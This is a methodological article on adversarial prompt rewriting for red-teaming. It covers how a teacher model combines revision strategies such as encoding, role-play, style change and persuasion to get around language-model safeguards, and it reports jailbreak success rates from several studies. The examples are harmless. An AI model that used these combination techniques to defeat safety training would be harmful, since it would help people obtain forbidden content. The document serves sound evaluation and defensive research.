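# Combining revision strategies in adversarial prompts: how reliably a teacher model does it and what that says about red-teaming coverage

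## Rewriting a harmful request to test a model's safeguards

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone commit a crime or build a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its reasoning before it answers.

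Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned from text. Usually, people compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Declining to write malware then scores better than writing it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) describes two later additions. An instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's, and deliberative alignment has the model reason about whether a request is safe before it answers.

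A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. FAR.AI uses "jailbreak" only for techniques that succeed. The difference matters mainly when calculating a success rate, because the denominator should include failed attempts.

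Rewriting harmful requests is one kind of red-teaming, the practice of probing a system for behaviour its developer does not want. Red-teaming used to yield mainly qualitative findings, such as a list of weaknesses to repair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that people increasingly use it to produce numbers, which they then use to rank models and attacks. Rewriting lends itself to counting because a model can do it thousands of times.

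### From seed request to verdict

A seed request is the original harmful request. A teacher model, which many papers call the attacker, rewrites it using one or more revision strategies, which are named ways of changing the request's wording or setting that should keep its aim the same. The rewrite goes to the target model, whose safeguards are being tested. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the target's answer fulfils the seed request.

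As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs an assistant that chats with readers about a new novel and has instructions never to reveal the ending. The seed request is "How does the novel end?", and the assistant declines to answer.

In a single-strategy prompt, the teacher might apply "fictional setting" by writing a scene in which two members of a reading club meet, and asking the assistant to write what the one who has finished the book tells the other about the last chapter. If the strategy is "change of style", the teacher rewrites the same question as a formal nineteenth-century letter. For a combined prompt, the teacher receives both strategies and should write a nineteenth-century letter from one club member to the other that still asks for the ending.

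The rewrite may use only one of the two strategies, for example if the letter is in period style but has no club or story. It may also drift into asking what the novel is about, which the assistant can answer without revealing anything it should withhold.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the description of an automatic red-teaming system from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, gives the generation step as a formula. Write $q$ for the seed request and $\mathbb{T}$ for the pool of strategies. The system draws $n$ strategies from the pool and then samples a rewrite $x$ from the teacher:

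$$T=\{t_1,\dots,t_n\}\sim\mathbb{T},\qquad x\sim M_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid q,\,T).$$

The result is a single-strategy prompt when $n=1$ and a combined prompt when $n\geq 2$. The target then produces an answer $y\sim M_{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid x)$, and the judge returns $J(q,y)$, which is 1 if the answer fulfils the seed request and 0 otherwise.

The teacher writes $x$ after receiving $q$ and $T$, but the notation does not guarantee that $x$ contains every strategy in $T$ or still asks for $q$. The judge also ignores the rewrite and compares the answer only with the seed request. So if the letter contains only a question about what the novel is about, and the assistant answers it, the judge records a 0. It would record the same score if a safeguard had held, even though this prompt never tested one.

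The WildTeaming system applies two filters to the teacher's rewrites before they reach the target model. One discards rewrites that are off topic, and the other discards rewrites that no longer contain a risky request. The teacher tries again until a rewrite passes both.

### Two attack success rates

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name covers at least two quantities. For $N$ seed requests with $K$ attempts at each,

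$$\text{ASR per attempt}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(q_i,y_{ik}),$$

$$\text{ASR per seed request}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,k\le K:\;J(q_i,y_{ik})=1\big].$$

*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red-teaming with assumed personas, uses the per-attempt rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The per-seed rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the per-seed rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates (ASRs) are per-seed rates, even though the name suggests a share of attacks.

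The per-attempt and per-seed ASR can differ widely. If ten differently worded seed requests for the novel's ending are each rewritten twenty times, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the per-attempt ASR is 5%. The per-seed ASR can range from 10%, if all ten successes come from one seed request, to 100%, if each seed request has one.

The per-seed rate also climbs with effort alone. If every attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

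$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues consider an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts ($p=0.01$). Over ninety attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts are seldom independent, and some requests are much harder than others, so the calculation is more useful as an illustration than as a prediction.

Extra tries can raise the ASR considerably. An earlier evaluation had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat (a small open model from Meta) complied with 31% of 160 requests when it gave a single answer to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests without rewriting them, sampled fifty answers to each at a setting that makes the model's output unusually random, and found a per-seed ASR of 83%. That figure is high partly because several of the requests ask for nothing a provider forbids. Even so, a combined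 prompt with fifty tries would look much better than a single-strategy prompt with one, and the comparison wouldn't show whether combining strategies helped.

A per-seed rate can also hide a real difference. Switching off WildTeaming's two filters in a test against the open model Vicuna-7B left the per-seed ASR at 95.1% but raised the average number of queries before a success from 2.46 to 3.64. An ASR should therefore be reported with its unit, the number of attempts and the judge used, since the judge's errors can shift the figure in either direction.

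### From hand-made combinations to written ones

Automated testing is older than the practice of combining strategies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model generates test cases, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. This method has no fixed seed request and no list of strategies for revising one.

Wei and colleagues made the case for combining revision strategies in 2023, when they proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which being safe means doing badly at one of the other two. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some inputs, such as encoded text, that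 it has never learned to refuse.

From these two ideas they built attacks by hand and tried them, next to some popular ones from the internet, on 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own red-teaming. Three of the simple attacks were an instruction about how the answer must begin, a set of restrictions on its wording, and an encoding of the request. The authors labelled every answer themselves. The shares of requests that each attack broke on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models available, were these:

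| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed opening alone | 22% | 0% |
| Restricted wording alone | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding alone | 34% | 38% |
| All three combined | 56% | 66% |
| The three, plus a change of style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, plus a website format and other formatting constraints | 94% | 81% |

Each attack got one answer per request, with the model's output randomness set to zero, so the combinations did not succeed more often by having more tries. They were also not tuned specifically to those 32 requests, since the largest combination succeeded on 93% of 317 further, previously unexamined requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude v1.3. The last two rows for Claude differ by a single request, so the table should not be taken to show that every added strategy helps.

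The combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model. Wei and colleagues attribute this to its inability to understand such complicated inputs, which would mean that some of its apparent safety came from this limitation rather than from its safeguards.

These results cover models from 2023 and combinations that three researchers chose by hand. Shida and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested the idea again on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with newer safety training. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven harm categories (14.3%), and a combination of three succeeded in five (71.4%). This agrees with the 2023 result, but seven categories allow only a rough comparison. Only one of the three techniques has a reported score on its own, and a pair of them did as well as all three.

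Writing combinations by hand is slow, and the number of possible ones grows very fast. Wei and colleagues had already automated a small part of the job by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases that an attack should disguise. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) built directly on their finding and automated much more of the work. Each attack is a short program that chains text transformations together. In every round, a language model receives fifteen example programs and proposes twenty new ones. The system scores each proposal on five harmful requests and adds those that beat the average to the pool of examples. The search produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 each had an estimated success rate of 40% or more, averaged over requests.

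In WildTeaming, the model writes the new prompt itself, in ordinary prose, from a seed request and a handful of strategies that the researchers had gathered from real chat logs. This produces more natural text, but a model told to use four strategies may use only three. A program that encodes requests mostly avoids this problem, because running it applies the encoding.

By July 2026, combining known techniques had become a routine security test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke public jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them. They call a combination universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Among 1,000 random combinations, they found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced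 red-teamer chose 500 combinations instead, the counts were 385 and 231. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either method. Three years after Wei and colleagues found that the best models of 2023 were vulnerable to combined techniques, some leading models were still highly vulnerable, while others resisted this toolkit.

### Testing, training and two kinds of teacher

Developers use rewritten requests both to test models and to train models or filters. WildTeaming used its rewritten requests to build WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts paired with suitable responses. The set contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and rewritten forms. The harmless requests are included to keep a model from learning to refuse every request written in a form that attackers use. In the stand-in case, a model trained only on hostile letters would learn to refuse all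 letters, so the publisher would add period letters from reading-club members asking when the author was born.

Newer systems generate the prompts during training. In *MAGIC* (2026), an attacker model rewrites 30,000 WildJailbreak requests, half harmful and half benign, while a defender model learns to handle the results. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the attacker declare its strategy with each rewrite, and reward it for strategies it has used little so far. They found that an ordinary instruction-following model used as the attacker refuses too many of the harmful seed requests and does not reliably declare a strategy, so they had to fine-tune it first on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

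If a rewrite no longer asks for anything harmful, using it in a test makes the target model look safer than it is. If it is used in training, it is still labeled "harmful", so the model learns to refuse harmless requests.

In this literature, "teacher" can also mean a stronger system whose output is used to train a small model. Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *KDA*, ran three existing attack methods against four target models and kept the 600 prompts that succeeded. They added 200 prompts in which GPT-4o had mixed the three formats, and used all 800 to fine-tune and validate an open model, Vicuna-13B, which then wrote its own attacks. With up to 120 queries per request, its per-seed ASR was 88.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 4.5% on Claude 2.1. Here the teachers are the attack methods, while the student model writes the new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar teaching role in the work of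 Yu and colleagues. The term "teacher model" is best reserved for whatever model rewrites the seed request, however it learned to do so.

Any claim about combined prompts depends on what the teacher model produces. The first question is fidelity, which is how often a rewrite uses all the strategies when the model is given two or more, and whether it still asks for what the seed request asked for. Until someone measures this, a success rate for "combined" prompts may describe prompts that don't combine any strategies. The second question is whether combined prompts defeat safeguards more often than single-strategy prompts, given the same requests, judge and number of attempts. The third is coverage, which is how much of the space of requests, strategies and combinations a set of prompts tests, and whether that is enough to support a claim of broad testing. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 of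 the more than 100 million combinations that their 67 building blocks allow.

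## What counts as one revision strategy and what counts as a combination

Published inventories of revision strategies range from seven entries to more than five thousand. Much of the difference comes from how finely researchers divide similar material. The same rewrite can therefore count as one strategy under one inventory and a combination under another.

### From seven strategies to 5,688

The largest inventory, in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, comes from real conversations. The paper starts with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It keeps the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with only light safety training. A manual reading of about 200 of these produced 35 strategies, which the paper calls tactics, with a definition for each.

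GPT-4 extended the list. For each prompt, it extracted the plain request, named every strategy it could find, old or new, and copied the words that showed each one. It also defined each new strategy. This produced 105,438 mentions, many describing the same strategy under different names. To merge these duplicates, the researchers turned the definitions into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings, and grouped them at a similarity threshold of 0.75. That left 5,688 clusters, averaging about 19 mentions each.

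A stricter threshold would have given more clusters. At 0.75, the grouping works well in some cases and badly in others. One published cluster brings together seven definitions that all amount to placing the request in an invented scene. Another, named for role-play as a rule-breaking character, also contains threats to the model's existence, which are a form of pressure and need no role-play. The clustering may also have split single strategies into several clusters. The two chat collections gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately and 5,688 together, so pooling them removed only about 740. The two groups of users may have favoured different strategies, or GPT-4 may have described the same strategies in words too different for the clustering to match.

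At the other extreme, *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives the teacher model seven "principles": generate, expand, shorten, rephrase, phrase insertion, style change and replace words. These are edits to a text, and none is specifically for adding a fictional setting. For the assistant that must not reveal a novel's ending, the reading-club scene could count as "generate", which means writing an entirely new prompt with the same goal, or as "expand", which means adding three sentences at the beginning. The nineteenth-century letter would count as "style change".

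Data formats such as JSON and CSV show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 35 hand-made WildTeaming strategies include separate entries for putting a request into JSON and into CSV. Timm and colleagues have one building block for structured data and treat JSON, YAML and XML as "variants" of it. A researcher who tests two of these formats has tested two strategies by the first count and one by the second.

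The effect is easy to measure in inventories with several levels. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide prompt injections (texts meant to override the instructions of an application or its user) into six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks. The median template contains three techniques but only two classes, and 38.3% of the templates fall within a single class. The finer labels are also slightly less reliable. Agreement between the model's labels and the first author's was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement.

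Their scheme also counts a plain command as a technique, so an unrevised request starts with a count of one, and a command inside a fictional scene has a count of two. Counts of "strategies per prompt" from different inventories are therefore comparable only if each inventory also gives its count for an unrevised request.

A broader scheme can count a combination as a single strategy. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, one of which covers both impersonation and fictional scenarios. Asking the assistant to play a librarian in an invented town would fall within that one family, whereas Damianakis and Psounis would record both a persona and a fiction. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves a "mixed" category for attacks that exploit more than one kind of weakness, such as competing objectives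 and mismatched generalization, so two strategies that exploit the same weakness would not count as mixed.

Careless detection can count one strategy as several. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack system, identifies 28 categories of technique by searching successful prompts for keywords. The words "academic" and "study" are keywords for both "educational framing" and "research context". If a reader asking for the novel's ending mentions an academic study of last chapters, that one phrase counts as two strategies.

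Counting strategies requires a rule for when two rewrites use the same one. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) offers such a rule for injections. Two attacks have the same technique shape, however different their wording, if they match on four components: how the attack breaks out of its context, the kind of privilege it gains, its list of aims and the channel that returns results. Such a rule can be too coarse for some purposes, but it lets two people reach the same count.

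### Four ways to combine two strategies

Even with a fixed list of strategies, "combining" can mean at least four things. The examples below again use a fictional setting and a period style where possible.

**Functions in sequence.** The output of one change becomes the input of the next. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ each turn one text into another, the combination is

$$g(s)=f_2(f_1(s)).$$

For example, $f_1$ could reverse the words in "How does the novel end?", giving "end? novel the does How", and $f_2$ could put "Dear Sir," in front. A teacher can also write the reading-club scene first and then rewrite it in period style, though the second step may change more than the style.

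In **weaving**, the teacher applies both strategies in one rewrite, as in the nineteenth-century letter from one club member to another. A line such as "Pray tell me, dear Harriet, how the tale concludes" is part of the fiction and is also in the period style, so removing the style while keeping the fiction would require rewriting the sentence.

**Nesting** puts one frame inside another. For example, in a modern reading-club scene, a member reads aloud an old letter containing the request for the ending, so the request is inside both frames. WildTeaming's hand-made list has an entry for folding a request into another task, so some nested prompts would count as using an extra strategy for the nesting itself.

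In **juxtaposition**, the strategies merely appear in the same message. A paragraph of nineteenth-century prose about the weather might come before a club scene in plain modern English with a request for the ending. Someone using a checklist would find both strategies, but only the fiction affects the request. The message might instead contain two requests for the ending, one in each form, which is closer to two attempts than to one combined prompt.

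Deleting one strategy helps tell these cases apart. Deleting the paragraph about the weather leaves the request and its setting unchanged. Deleting the letter removes the request from the nested prompt, and someone would have to put the question back into the club scene. The woven version has no separate passage to delete.

Damianakis and Psounis attach each label to the shortest stretch of text that carries out the strategy, and they allow only obfuscation, which includes rewording, to share a stretch with another class. This rule suits nested and juxtaposed strategies, which usually have their own passages, but it is harder to apply when a single sentence supplies both a fictional world and a reason to comply.

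### Order, conflict and inclusion

When strategies are applied in sequence, their order can change the result. Reversing a question's words and then adding "Dear Sir," leaves the greeting intact, but adding the greeting first and then reversing everything gives "end? novel the does How Sir, Dear". Order also matters in nesting, since a letter inside a club scene is a different prompt from a club scene inside a letter. Timm and colleagues therefore define a combination by its building blocks and their arrangement. In WildTeaming, the teacher receives a set of strategies but no instructions on how to arrange them.

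Xiong and colleagues have the teacher apply all the chosen principles at once and treat their order as irrelevant. They argue that a fixed sequence would complicate the task and might confuse the teacher. This is reasonable for woven strategies, which have no visible order in the finished text, but order can matter for two of their principles, shortening and expanding. If a teacher shortens the club scene and then expands it, the result is three new sentences followed by a brief scene. If it expands first, the shortening also condenses the new sentences and may remove most signs of the expansion. If it does both at once, a reader can't tell from the length whether it followed both instructions.

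Other pairs conflict more directly. For example, a prompt can hardly be polite throughout and also consist of threats. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) found that most chains of prompt transformations did no better than single transformations. It lists mutual cancellation and structural incompatibility among the reasons. Researchers who sample combinations at random therefore need a rule for pairs that cannot coexist. They can exclude these pairs in advance, which changes the set under study, or let the teacher decide how to handle them.

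WildTeaming instructs the teacher model to use as many of the assigned strategies as possible, but the teacher may skip any that conflict with the request or with each other. It may also add strategies from outside the list. The rewrite can therefore contain fewer or more strategies than were assigned.

It is harder to notice that one strategy includes another than that two strategies conflict. "Generate" in the CoP inventory permits any new prompt with the same goal, so it can cover nearly everything that "rephrase", "expand" and "style change" do. Xiong and colleagues recorded the combination of "generate", "expand" and "rephrase" in 5.7% of the successful attacks they analysed. A reader who saw only the finished prompts would struggle to tell that combination from "generate" alone.

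The novel example has the same flaw. A nineteenth-century letter needs a writer and a recipient, so "change of style" also adds a small fictional setting. Setting rules for such cases beforehand can reduce double counting in an inventory. When two labels in the same class match one construction, Damianakis and Psounis apply the more specific one, or both if the labels are equally specific.

### Composition by code and composition by instruction

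A program can apply a chain of changes exactly. The H4RM3L programs of Doumbouya and colleagues are also independent of any particular request, so the same program can transform "How does the novel end?" and many other questions. The researchers also include an identity transformation, which leaves the request unchanged and provides a baseline with no strategy.

Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, adds a way to check the result. Each of his 20 transformations $f$ must have an inverse $f^{-1}$ that recovers the original text:

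$$f^{-1}(f(s))=s.$$

For a chain of three, a decoder undoes the last change first:

$$g(s)=f_3(f_2(f_1(s))),\qquad g^{-1}(t)=f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(t))).$$

To check the reversed question with its greeting, the decoder removes "Dear Sir," and puts the words back in order. If the output matches the seed request, the transformations preserved it, so nobody has to judge whether the new prompt still means the same thing. The target model may still fail to decode the prompt.

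The guarantee has limits. Huang restricts the order of some steps. Changes to whole words have to come before any encoding that removes word boundaries, and document formats should come last. He also accepts small losses. Morse code, for instance, doesn't preserve the alternating upper and lower case that another transformation produces. A language model that performs a formatting step itself may add elements the decoder wasn't written to handle. Some H4RM3L functions also call a language model, for example to make a request more persuasive, and those steps are no more certain than any other rewriting by a model.

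Even when strategies are defined in exact code, it can be ambiguous whether a prompt uses one or two. Three of Huang's transformations reverse text. One reverses all the characters, one reverses the characters within each word, and one reverses the order of the words. Applying the second and then the third gives the same result as the first. "How does the novel end?" becomes "?dne levon eht seod woH" either way, so the text can be described as the product of one transformation or two. Applying the same reversal twice restores the original text. The result would pass the decoder's check, even though the prompt would be the unchanged seed request.

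Doumbouya and colleagues face the same ambiguity at a larger scale. Their language has specialised functions for known techniques and two generic functions, one that adds text around a request and one that runs arbitrary code. Someone can write the same attack with either kind. They report that success generally rose with the number of functions in an attack, but that number depends partly on how someone writes the attack.

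A teacher following instructions can do things that are hard to write as a fixed function, such as inventing a reading club that suits the particular novel, but it has no equivalent of the decoder. The WildTeaming teacher also samples its words with some randomness, so two rewrites of the same request with the same strategies can differ in how faithful they are, and a person or another model has to check each one.

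### Single-strategy prompts often contain several strategies

To find out whether combining strategies helps, researchers need prompts that contain only one. Ordinary rewrites seldom do. The WildTeaming researchers applied their labelling method to prompts from other sources as well, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives these averages:

| Source of the prompts | Strategies per prompt |
|---|---|
| Real users, both chat collections | 6.26 |
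| "Do Anything Now" jailbreak templates | 6.57 |
| TAP, an extension of PAIR | 4.68 |
| PAIR | 4.64 |
| PAP | 3.93 |
| Three public safety-training sets | 1.77 to 2.07 |

In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's response, and revises the prompt until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Unlike WildTeaming, neither method samples a combination of strategies for the attacker to apply, but their prompts still contain about four or five strategies.

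These figures depend on how strategies are counted. The researchers told GPT-4 to find every strategy, which encourages long lists, and gave it an inventory with many overlapping entries. The safety-training prompts score nearly two, although the researchers consider them too simple to prepare a model for adversarial use, so part of each total probably reflects features of ordinary prompts. Even after subtracting two from every score, PAIR would have more than two strategies per prompt and PAP nearly two.

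The figure for users is also hard to compare with the others because it covers only prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that had worked against a lightly trained model. If prompts with more strategies were more likely to meet both conditions, the average for everyone who tried to get around a safeguard would be lower than 6.26. The table is therefore stronger evidence that automated rewrites contain several strategies than it is that people use more strategies than machines.

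Assigning a model one strategy doesn't stop it from adding others. A model asked for a fictional setting may well add a character with a profession, a respectable purpose and a requested format, because stories and requests often contain them. CoP makes such additions part of its procedure. The teacher first rewrites the seed request with no principle assigned, mainly to avoid refusals at the next stage, and then applies its chosen principles to that rewrite. "Expand" alone was the most common choice in the successful attacks that Xiong and colleagues analysed, at 12%, but each of those prompts also contains whatever the teacher added during the free rewrite. If an attempt scores better than the previous best without succeeding, the next round builds on it, so the recorded principles may describe only the latest of several edits.

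*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) assigns strategies more cleanly. It combines each strategy in its pool with each of 28,000 simple requests, so every prompt has one assigned strategy and every strategy is applied to the same requests. Differences between the requests therefore cannot explain the results. However, this design alone does not ensure that the finished prompt contains nothing beyond the assigned strategy.

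### What a clean control would require

The closest model for a proper control comes from work on a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or the evidence in a refund dispute. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases and identified six parts of the agent's decision that planted text could target, including its goal, its rules and its beliefs about the current situation. Within each case, only the planted text changes, while the task, the attacker, the place where the text appears and the harmful outcome stay the same.

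A single-strategy attack had to be plausible for the attacker to write, target only its assigned part of the decision, and justify the harmful outcome without help from another argument. Of the 540 possible pairs of case and target, 466 kept at least one attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote up to three attacks for each pair, 1,343 in all, and people who checked a sample agreed with the assigned target 96.4% of the time. Each case also has one compound attack that combines several kinds of argument.

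The same approach could be adapted for rewritten requests. The teacher should first rewrite every seed request without an assigned strategy. These rewrites would serve the same purpose as the identity transformation in H4RM3L, but would also show the teacher's writing habits. Someone who doesn't know the assignments should then label every strategy in all the prompts, including the unassigned rewrites. A prompt would count as single-strategy if it contained the assigned strategy and otherwise only what the unassigned rewrites usually contain. In the novel example, the teacher would have to put the letter in period style without adding a reading club.

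Combined prompts would use the same strategies, seed requests and number of attempts as single-strategy prompts. Because a prompt with two strategies will usually be longer, some single-strategy prompts could include neutral material, such as a paragraph about the weather in the same modern English as the rest, to show whether length alone makes a difference. Researchers should do all the filtering before the target model answers. Otherwise, they might unintentionally keep the prompts that support their hypothesis.

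Filtering reduces the data, as the 74 lost pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest. It will remove strategies that are hard to isolate more often, so the result will apply mainly to strategies that separate easily. Timm and colleagues distinguish "core strategies", which can carry a request on their own, from transformations such as encodings, which need some content to act on. A transformation can still have a single-strategy control if it acts directly on the seed request. A strategy that makes sense only inside another one has no such control, so researchers can study only what it adds to that other strategy.

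Without such a control, a comparison can hide most of the effect it is meant to measure. Let $p_1$ be the success rate of prompts that really contain one strategy, and $p_2$ the rate for prompts that contain two. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly single-strategy prompts contain both, and that a share $f$ of the supposedly combined prompts do, while the rest of each group contain one. If success depends only on how many strategies are present, the difference between the two groups is

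$$\big[f p_2+(1-f)p_1\big]-\big[c p_2+(1-c)p_1\big]=(f-c)(p_2-p_1).$$

If the true rates are 20% for one strategy and 40% for two, combining strategies adds 20 percentage points. But if half of the prompts assigned one strategy contain both, and 80% of the prompts assigned both do, the measured difference is only 6 points. If the two shares are equal, the measured difference is zero, however much combining helps. Real prompts vary in more ways than this calculation allows, but researchers who report only the number of strategies they assigned leave both shares, $f$ and $c$, unknown.

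## Whether the teacher model applies every strategy and keeps the request intact

A combined prompt is a useful test only if the teacher complies, the output is well formed, every assigned strategy is present, and the text still makes the original request. A teacher asked for the nineteenth-century letter between reading-club members could leave out the club or the question about the ending. It might also refuse, or answer the question instead of rewriting it.

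Let $A$ stand for agreement, $W$ for a well-formed output, $F$ for the presence of all assigned strategies, and $I$ for intact intent. With $n$ strategies assigned, the usable yield is

$$Y_n=P(A)\,P(W\mid A)\,P(F\mid A,W)\,P(I\mid A,W,F).$$

Each factor is the share of outputs that pass one check among those that passed the earlier checks. Multiplying rates measured separately on all outputs would give the wrong result, because a refusal contains no strategies and no request and would lower several of the rates at once.

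Suppose the teacher complies 96% of the time, 98% of its outputs are well formed, 81% of those contain both assigned strategies, and 90% of those keep the request intact. The yield is then about 69%. If the teacher is assigned five strategies and only 59% of well-formed outputs contain them all, the yield falls to 50%, assuming the other rates stay the same. They probably would change, since each extra strategy is another chance to lose the request.

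### The arithmetic of applying every strategy

Strategy fidelity, the share of assigned strategies that are present, can be high even when few rewrites contain all of them. If each strategy is present with probability 0.9, fidelity is 90% regardless of how many are assigned. If the strategies also succeed or fail independently, the chance that all $n$ are present is $0.9^n$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows. Under the same assumption of independence, each strategy would have to be present 97% of the time for 81% of rewrites to contain all seven assigned strategies.

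Independence is only one possibility. At one extreme, the teacher's failures all fall in the same rewrites, so 90% are complete however many strategies it receives. At the other, no rewrite lacks more than one strategy, and each additional strategy spoils a further 10%. These are the complete shares in each case:

| Strategies assigned | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
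|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 7 | 30% | 48% | 90% |

Failures to apply different strategies tend to coincide if some seed requests are awkward to rewrite at all, or if the teacher sometimes ignores most of its instructions. They also tend to coincide when strategies overlap, as a period letter and a fictional setting do. Conflicts between strategies make failures less likely to coincide. For example, a teacher that has to keep a prompt short may fit in a fictional setting or an elaborate style, but seldom both.

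The assumption of independence can be wrong by at most nine points with two strategies, but with seven it is of little use unless someone has checked it.

The calculation also assumes that the teacher applies each strategy 90% of the time even when it has others to apply. A teacher might write in a period style almost every time when that is the only strategy, but fail to when it also has to invent a club, flatter the assistant and ask for a table.

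### Evidence from ordinary writing and coding tasks

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this arithmetic on harmless tasks. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip, and added between one and ten simple instructions about keywords, length, formatting or punctuation. They left out combinations that no text could satisfy. A program checked whether each instruction was followed, so scoring required no judgement.

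Multiplying the success rates that the instructions had when each appeared alone gave an estimate that missed the true share of complete answers by 21 percentage points with five instructions and 34 with ten, averaged over six models. Multiplying the rates that the same instructions had alongside four or nine others gave an estimate that missed by only 4 and 2 points. So failures within an answer were close to independent, but the individual success rates changed with the number of instructions.

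The change was sometimes drastic. In a similar test with programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was its only style instruction, but 20% of the time when it had five more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. Multiplying a teacher's fidelity rates for single strategies could therefore greatly overestimate its fidelity when the strategies are combined.

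The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable as style instructions accumulated. If rewriting behaves the same way, a teacher model given too many strategies would drop some of them and keep the request intact. The parallel is imperfect because many revision strategies directly change how the request appears, while a limit on line length barely affects what a program does.

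These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models did better than comparable models without that training, and DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one before answering. IFScale, a larger test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in 2025, asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. Two to seven rules of that sort should be easy for a leading model in late 2026.

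Revision strategies are less definite than keyword rules. A keyword is either in the text or missing, whereas a fictional setting can be a full scene or the two words "imagine that". Harada and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for instructions about meaning. Their instructions were also compatible with one another, and nothing in the tasks gave a model a reason to refuse. Their general finding, that success with one instruction poorly predicts success with several, is probably the one that carries over best to revision strategies.

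*Skill-Mix* (2023) is a closer parallel. This evaluation draws $k$ language skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that shows all $k$ skills. One task is to write three sentences about duelling that contain a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. As with randomly drawn revision strategies, the model has to find one situation that fits all the requirements, and it can seldom copy an existing text because few contain that particular mixture.

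The scoring in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), which builds on this evaluation, suits rewritten requests well. A text can earn one point for each skill and three for general requirements. "Full marks" is the share of texts that earn every point. A separate score is the fraction of skills present, or zero if the text fails any general requirement. For rewritten requests, "full marks" would be the share of complete, usable prompts. Theскill fraction would measure fidelity, with no credit for a well-written period letter that no longer asks the original question.

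A model may also be unable to show one of the skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used the evaluation on a small Llama model and deliberately selected two skills, both forms of logical argument, that the model performed badly on. If a teacher model is similarly bad at one strategy, its failure to combine that strategy with another is weak evidence about its ability to combine strategies. Telling the two problems apart requires separate results for each strategy.

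In *Skill Neologisms*, GPT-5 judged which skills were present. Researchers can hardly avoid using a model to check thousands of texts for style or setting, but its grades can hide the decline they are trying to measure. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers that their program had already checked. With five instructions, 57.4% of answers were complete according to the program and 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. GPT-4o's grades therefore showed a drop of only 16 points when the true drop was 36.

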